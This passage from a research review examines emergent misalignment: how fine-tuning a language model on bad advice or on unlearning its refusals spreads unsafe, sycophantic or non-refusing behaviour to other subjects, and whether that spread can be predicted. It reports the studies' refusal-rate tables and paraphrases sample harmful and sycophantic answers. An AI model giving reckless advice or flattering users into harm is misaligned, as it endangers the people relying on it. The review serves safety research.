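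They applied this separately to cybersecurity and to a category they call safety, in one Mistral and one Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the percentage of requests refused:

| Model | Safety | Cybersecurity | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 94.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Mistral, cybersecurity refusals unlearned | 64.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 | 99.0 |
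| Mistral, safety refusals unlearned | 36.6 | 10.0 | 39.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen, original | 98.0 | 93.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity refusals unlearned | 91.0 | 10.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen, safety refusals unlearned | 18.3 | 13.0 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had a limited effect in other areas, apart from a 30-point drop in Mistral's safety refusals. Unlearning safety refusals also removed most cybersecurity refusals, almost as many as targeting them directly. Qwen's refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded dangerous also fell, from 51.5% to 10.5%. That suggests the training had weakened a general tendency to refuse.

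But "safety" is a broad label. The team had GPT-3.5 sort public test questions into the categories, and some of the questions it labeled as safety may have been close to cybersecurity or bias. Part of the apparent spread could therefore be the intended effect, counted in a different category. The paper also uses "emergent misalignment" to mean fewer refusals, which is different from a model volunteering that it wants to take over the world.

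Adding examples of refusals from the other areas to the training data restored some of the refusals the models had lost. Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity returned to its original level of 69.5%, but its rate on bias reached only 56.5%. Qwen recovered to 55% on cybersecurity, still far below its original 93%. A developer who wants to change only one area therefore has to protect the others explicitly and test each one afterwards.

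### Explanations for the spread

One explanation is that the model adopts a persona. In pretraining it learned to continue text by many kinds of writer, including careless and malicious ones. If fine-tuning then rewards bad car advice, the model can fit the examples by becoming more like a malicious adviser in general, just as well as by learning thousands of separate mistakes about cars. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* supports this account. The account would also explain why wrong answers in eight unrelated subjects had such similar effects, and why good answers to one task can undo damage done by another. But both results are also consistent with any other general change in the model's behavior.

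A persona active everywhere should affect all areas fairly evenly, but the effects are often uneven. Similarity between subjects may explain this unevenness. Before any unlearning, Mushtaq and colleagues gave the model 200 prompts from each area, found the main direction of its internal activity in an early layer, and compared the areas. In Mistral, cybersecurity was most similar to safety, while safety overlapped with all the other areas. The refusals later fell in roughly that pattern. The researchers intervened in only two areas, though, so the match could be a coincidence.

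The pretrained model's existing associations may determine what counts as similar. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted some of the unevenness from a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues found that adding many examples of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text did not prevent emergent misalignment. This is evidence against a simple version of the idea, in which models misbehave because they were trained on stories about AI systems misbehaving.

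These explanations can all be partly right. A shared persona could explain why the effect spreads to distant subjects, and similarity could explain how strong it is in each one. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to test a case where their predictions differ, such as whether fine-tuning a model on bad car advice affects its answers about motorcycles more than its answers about how to treat a friend.

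### Doubts about the measurements

The choice of test questions can exaggerate the spread. A model trained on risky investments may recommend gambling when asked how to make money quickly, but that is close to what it learned. A spread that persists after such questions are removed is much more convincing. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examines misalignment caused by bad examples in the prompt instead of by fine-tuning. It uses 64 questions meant to reveal broad misbehaviour, but only 35 remained after the researchers removed every question related to finance, physical risk, medical safety, illegality or vulnerable people. They also grouped questions with similar meanings into 16 families so that rewordings would not count as independent evidence.

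Fine-tuning on any narrow set of answers can also change a model, even if the answers are good. To separate this effect from that of bad answers, researchers can train a control model on the same requests with good answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 training sets from this research, 41 of which earlier work had reported to cause emergent misalignment. Its main experiments use 13 sets, 12 of which have a matched control. They use the most blatant version of each set and at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak result is less likely to come from a shortage of data. This suits a benchmark, but the results may overstate the effect of a few accidental errors in a company's training data.

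Language models often score the responses, and the results depend on the cut-off used. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate responses for harm and counted only the highest rating, 5, as a successful attack. This might exclude a response that gives half the answer among many warnings, but a lower cut-off would also include harmless responses. Using the same judge to compare models before and after training removes much of this problem, unless training changes the style of the answers in a way that affects the ratings, as long reasoning could.

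Another difficulty is that a damaged model may produce incoherent text that neither refuses nor helps. When Mushtaq and colleagues first tried to unlearn safety refusals in Qwen by training a small set of added parameters, the model began to refuse in the form of computer code. They switched to training the whole model and stopped before its score on a sample of MMLU subjects had dropped by 3%, which guards against the simplest kind of damage. The final unlearned models scored within about two points of the originals on the full MMLU. The drop in refusals therefore wasn't caused by the models becoming unable to answer, though a multiple-choice test can't show whether their free-form answers made sense.

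### Behaviour and knowledge in a removed subject

The Mushtaq experiment shows most directly that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in several areas while its knowledge stays almost constant. None of these teams fine-tuned a model trained on filtered data, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a subject the model had never learned, but the other results suggest some predictions.

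If a company fine-tuned Rathi and Radford's medical model, which was trained on almost no medical text, to give reckless financial advice, the recklessness might well spread to medical questions. The model could tell someone with chest pain to ignore it and go for a run, since that requires no medical knowledge. It still couldn't name a drug that would make the pain worse, because the financial examples wouldn't have taught it one. Filtering therefore protects against harm that depends on specialised facts, but not against a general tendency to give careless or hostile answers.

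The same distinction applies to refusals. If training a model to stop refusing cybersecurity requests also makes it more willing to answer questions about dangerous viruses, a model whose training data excluded weapons-related biology would try to answer and mostly fail. The filter would still provide some protection, unless the user supplies the missing facts in the prompt.

Training on mathematics raised scores on GPQA, which includes biology. The mathematics problems can have taught the models very little biology, so the models probably got better at reasoning with what they already knew. A model trained on data with biology filtered out has less knowledge to reason with, so its closed-book score should rise less than an unfiltered model's. Its open-book score could rise as much, since the passage supplies the facts. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models show that even a closed-book gap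 can narrow a little this way when the test partly measures a general skill, such as judging mutations.

None of this shows that leaving a subject out of pretraining changes a model's behaviour in other subjects. In the experiments on behaviour, researchers trained a model on new examples, trained it against its own refusals, or put bad examples in its prompt. These methods all push the model towards particular behaviour, which leaving a subject out does not do. When filtering has changed behaviour, as in Tice and colleagues' work on text about AI, the deleted text was about how to behave.

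## Predicting behaviour in one area from tests in another

Testing a fine-tuned model in a few subjects is enough only if the results predict how it behaves in the others. In the experiments on bad advice, the harm often spread unevenly across subjects, but an uneven spread can still be predictable if the pattern is the same each time.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba. To make the models unsafe, they used Turner and colleagues' bad advice on medicine and extreme sports. One example is telling a beginner skateboarder to start with flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. To make the models sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, they used legal and medical questions. In one, a user wants to answer a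 rival's legal threat by sending over all his company's confidential information, and the model agrees that this is best.

The team trained each model on one subject at a time. They then asked it new questions from that subject (in-domain) and from others (out-of-domain), such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. Another language model judged the answers. They repeated this while varying the training settings, especially the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, so some runs barely changed the model and others changed it a great deal. Each run gives a pair of unsafe-answer rates, for example 80% on medicine and 54% on home repairs.

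### From one rate to the other

Rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so pairs of rates tend to form a curve when plotted as plain percentages. The probit transform straightens the curve by stretching both ends of the scale. It replaces each percentage with the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 1.10. A rate of 0% or 100% would become infinite, so the team added half an answer to the unsafe count and one to the total. With this adjustment, zero unsafe answers out of 256 counts as 0.2%.

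After the transform, the pairs lie close to a straight line:

probit(out-of-domain rate) = a + b × probit(in-domain rate)

Here a sets the height of the line, and the slope b shows how strongly the out-of-domain rate responds to the in-domain rate. With the invented values a = −0.4 and b = 0.6, the line makes these predictions:

| In-domain rate | Its probit | a + b × probit | Predicted out-of-domain rate |
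|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.84 | −0.90 | 18% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.40 | 34% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.59 | 72% |

As the in-domain rate rises by 60 points, from 20% to 80%, the out-of-domain rate rises by 36.

One line fitted all five models trained on medicine and tested on home repairs, accounting for 97% of the variation (R² = 0.97). R² was at least 0.9 for all ten pairs of subjects in the unsafe experiments.

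The two rates were nearly equal for sycophancy, so a model that endorsed 80% of bad legal ideas would endorse about 80% of bad financial ones. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. Another possible reason is the form of the questions. In the published examples from both law and medicine, the user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief. If the other subjects use the same form, a model could learn to agree with anything phrased that way, whatever the subject.

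### How well the line predicts a new model

A developer would want to use the line for a model that was not used to fit it. To test this, the team left out each model in turn, fitted the line to the other four, and predicted the omitted model's out-of-domain rates from its in-domain rates. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe behaviour and 0.94 for sycophancy. In 7 of the 50 tests of unsafe behaviour, R² was negative, meaning the line predicted less accurately than guessing the model's own average every time.

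In percentage points, however, the typical error was about the same for both behaviours, 10.1 for unsafe answers and 9.9 for sycophantic ones. R² compares the error with how much the rates vary, so it may be higher for sycophancy mainly because those rates vary more. With a typical error of about 10 points, a prediction of 18% could easily mean a true rate of 8% or 28%, and many developers would treat the two very differently.

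Some models also don't fit the shared line. When the team trained models on extreme sports and tested them on medicine, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. With the same invented value of −0.4 for a, a slope of 0.16 means that the out-of-domain rate rises only from 30% to 40% as the in-domain rate goes from 20% to 80%. The paper doesn't explain why OLMo differs, and a developer couldn't have known that it does without testing it on medicine.

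The rates also depend heavily on the judge. The team rescored about 547,000 answers on medicine and home repairs with the instructions from the original research on emergent misalignment, which count only clearly misaligned answers. The share of bad answers fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The points still formed a line with a similar slope, so the pattern doesn't depend on one judge. But a developer can't fit the line to one judge's rates and then apply it to another's.

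### Which training choices change the line

Most training settings moved a model along its line without changing the slope much. In the larger Qwen model, the slope for any pair of subjects varied by at most 0.13 across the tested amounts of weight decay, which discourages large parameters. Training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model changed the slope by no more than that. A developer who uses these methods to stop bad behaviour from spreading will mostly weaken what the model learns in-domain.

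Zhang and colleagues found a similar result using a different method. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. With only 24 test questions, some runs seemed to have an advantage of 10 to 19 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, the largest advantage was between 1.5 and 4.1 points, so most of the earlier differences were probably noise.

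The choice of layers did matter. These models pass text through 28 to 64 layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues tried training only three at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. From medicine to home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.37 for the last three and 0.63 for the first three.

A lower slope doesn't by itself mean less harm, because the whole line could be higher, so the team compared runs whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other. Over all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers reduced the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points. Where at least half of the in-domain answers were unsafe, the median reduction was 28 points. The method seems useful mainly when the model has learned the bad behaviour well. It made little difference to sycophancy. The slope also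 fell with depth when the team trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and scored it against reference answers, so a quirk of the judge can't explain the effect.

A line fitted to models trained in every layer could therefore predict poorly for a model trained only in its last few layers. The developer needs to know how the new model was fine-tuned as well as how it scored.

### Subjects nobody has tested

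Each line applies to one pair of subjects, and fitting it requires test results from both. Mukherjee and colleagues could fit a line from medicine to cooking only because they had tested the models on cooking. They have no line for tax advice and can't derive one from the formula.

A developer also can't safely reuse a slope measured for another pair of subjects. Even reversing the direction within one pair changed OLMo's slope, which was 0.16 from sports to medicine and 0.82 from medicine to sports. The method suits a developer who has tested several earlier models in both subjects and wants to skip the second test on the next one. It can't predict behaviour in a subject in which no model has been tested.

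Zhang and colleagues come somewhat closer to this, because they tried to predict which individual questions would draw harmful answers from information available before the narrow fine-tuning:

1. They gave each test question to the model before fine-tuning and recorded its internal activity on the question alone.
2. They measured how strong that activity was along 150 randomly chosen directions.
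3. They fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice or insecure code, sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question, and had language models score them from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).
4. They fitted a regression that predicts the scores from the 150 measurements, and checked it on questions left out of the fit.

The regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in harmlessness. Always guessing the average score gave a typical error of 24 to 27 points, and the regression reduced this to 16 to 21 points. When the team shuffled the scores among the questions, the regression lost its predictive power.

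The predictions worked about as well when the activity came from the pretrained model, before it had any chat or safety training. Some of what makes a question vulnerable is therefore already present after pretraining. The fine-tuning data matters too, since training the model on financial advice and on insecure code produced different patterns of harm across questions.

This method also needs some results from the fine-tuned model, because the regression is fitted to scored answers. The left-out questions came from the same collections as the rest, so the team didn't test the regression on an entirely new subject. The tests covered only Qwen models fine-tuned through a small set of added parameters.

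Another of the team's measurements needs no scored answers. For each test question, they calculated how much the model's internal activity before fine-tuning overlapped with its activity on the training questions. Where the overlap was greater, fine-tuning changed the activity in ways that better matched the changes on the training questions. In a middle layer, a curve based on this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the changes matched, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. This measurement might one day help with untested subjects, but a similar change in internal activity doesn't establish that the model will give a harmful answer.

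The in-domain rate can also fail to reveal a problem caused by training in that domain. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The lowest-rated answers caused the most misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too. A model trained on good chemistry answers might give few bad answers in chemistry, so a line fitted to models trained on bad advice could underestimate its misbehaviour elsewhere.

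### Why results in different areas usually move together

Mukherjee and colleagues took the probit line from research on image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image classifiers and compared each one's accuracy on pictures like those it had learned from with its accuracy on pictures from another source. For a popular set of small photographs and a later imitation of it, a line fitted 1,060 models with an R² of 0.997. Old and simple methods lay on the same line as modern networks.

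Training on a random sample of 1% to 80% of the pictures lowered both accuracies but left the models on the line. Models pretrained on a different collection and then trained on the usual pictures stayed on the line in two of the tasks, but followed a different line in a task with wildlife photographs. Sometimes the two accuracies did not follow a line. Among models that were 95% accurate at finding tumours in tissue samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

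Language models' benchmark scores also tend to rise and fall together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks. The researchers looked for the weighted average of the scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible, then for further combinations that capture what remains. The first combination, in effect general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second mostly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third mostly programming. Using combinations like these, the researchers could predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks from the results of weaker models.

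Newer studies mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70% and finds up to two smaller factors that stand out from chance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds and 0.79 between those of the same kind.

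The share depends on which models and tests a study includes. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also finds almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, though some of its correlations are based on as few as five models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, borderline factor. Models that score high on this factor do well at multi-step tasks but poorly at vision and mathematics.

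A strong general factor results partly from comparing very unequal models. Within each family that Ruan and colleagues examined, the factor rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and a model with a thousand times the compute will probably be better at nearly everything. Model size alone explains less of the factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores, but the number of parameters explained only a quarter of the differences in that factor.

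### Why removing one subject may break the prediction

These regularities were observed in ordinary models, and there are reasons to think they won't hold for a filtered one. The argument below is an inference, because none of these teams set out to test it.

A fitted line describes how the models in one group differ from one another. It predicts a new model well only if that model differs from the group in the same way. OLMo's slope and the wildlife photographs show that this can fail even when nobody has removed anything on purpose.

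Ordinary models differ mostly in general ability. The benchmark studies support this well for broad tests, but less well for narrow subjects, which they rarely measure separately. If it is true, a model that is better at physics than another will usually be better at medicine too, because its general ability is higher.

A filtered model differs from an otherwise identical unfiltered one mostly in the subject removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford's medical filter left physics ability intact, so the filtered model's physics score would be a very poor predictor of its medical score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that gives each model a single number for its capability and each benchmark a single number for its difficulty. No single capability number could fit Rathi and Radford's model, because any number that matched its physics score would be far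 too high for its medical score.

Filters don't delete text at random. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, random deletion made models worse at everything, which moved them down the line. Their mathematical explanation of the line shows why deliberate deletion could have a different effect. In a simplified setting, they treat a classifier as one direction in a space with very many dimensions, and the change from one test to another as a shift in a random direction. Two independently chosen directions in such a space are almost certainly close to perpendicular, so the shift affects every classifier in much the same way and they stay on one line. The possible deviation from the line shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions.

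This requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data with information about the shift could put a model above the line. A subject filter removes the data that would have helped with one particular shift, so it should put the model below the line on that subject.

There is also some evidence from language models that the choice of pretraining text can move the line. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 saved models to study how loss on one body of text relates to loss on another. Models trained on the same corpus lay on nearly the same curve, even when they differed in size or had quite different designs. Changing the corpus moved them to a new curve, and just removing duplicates from the Pile moved it slightly. The curves had this form:

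loss on text B ≈ K × (loss on text A − E_A)^κ + E_B

K and κ set the shape of the curve. E_A and E_B are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus could reach on texts A and B. If B is medical text and a filter has removed medicine from the corpus, E_B should be higher and the whole curve should shift upwards, because extra training on the remaining pages can't teach facts they don't contain. But the team compared entire corpora rather than removing single subjects, and the models they trained themselves were mostly small, at around 400 million parameters.

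Maiwald and colleagues' protein models provide the closest thing to a direct test. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved about as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral mutations, but less on viral ones. A prediction based only on the unfiltered models would have been nearly three times the improvement that the filtered models showed on viral mutations. The argument therefore looks fairly strong for knowledge, although proteins are very different from text.

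### Whether the argument extends to behaviour

The case is weaker for propensities, because recklessness learned from financial advice could spread to medicine whether or not the model knew any medicine. Mukherjee and colleagues' five models came from four developers, who presumably used different pretraining text, and most of the models still fell on the same line. This suggests that the line for behaviour can hold despite some differences in pretraining text, though probably none of these models was missing a whole subject that the team tested.

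Even if willingness stayed on the line, the measured unsafe rate might not. The medical judge's instructions in that study count inaccurate advice as unsafe if it could plausibly lead to harm. A model that knows no medicine would often give inaccurate advice even before being trained to be reckless, so its unsafe rate could be well above the line. The judge puts incoherent answers in a separate category, and the team dropped any evaluation where at least a quarter of the answers were incoherent, so a heavily filtered model might not appear on the chart.

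For weapons-related biology, the error could go the other way. If the judge counts an answer as harmful only when it would help someone, a filtered model's failed attempts to help would not count as harmful, however willing the model was.

### An experiment that would check it

A team could test both parts of the argument with models that differ only in their pretraining text:

1. Train three versions of a model: one on unfiltered text, one with medicine removed, and one with the same amount of text removed at random.
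2. Fine-tune each version on reckless financial advice, using a range of learning rates so that some runs learn much more of it than others.
3. Ask every resulting model about finance, cooking and medicine, and score the willingness to give reckless advice separately from factual accuracy.
4. Fit lines from finance to cooking and from finance to medicine using the unfiltered version, and measure how far the other two fall from them.

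The version with random deletions should stay on all the lines. If the argument is right, the version without medicine should stay on the lines for cooking but fall below the line for accuracy in medicine by more than the ordinary error of about ten points. If it stayed on that line too, the argument would be wrong, at least for a filter of that strength.

The result for willingness in medicine is harder to predict, but developers need it most. If the filtered model stayed on that line, they could estimate its recklessness in the removed subject from tests in other subjects; otherwise, they would have to test the removed subject directly. Since models trained on the same text tend to share a curve, a developer might be able to fit a new line to several filtered models and use it for later ones, but would first have to test the first group in the removed subject.
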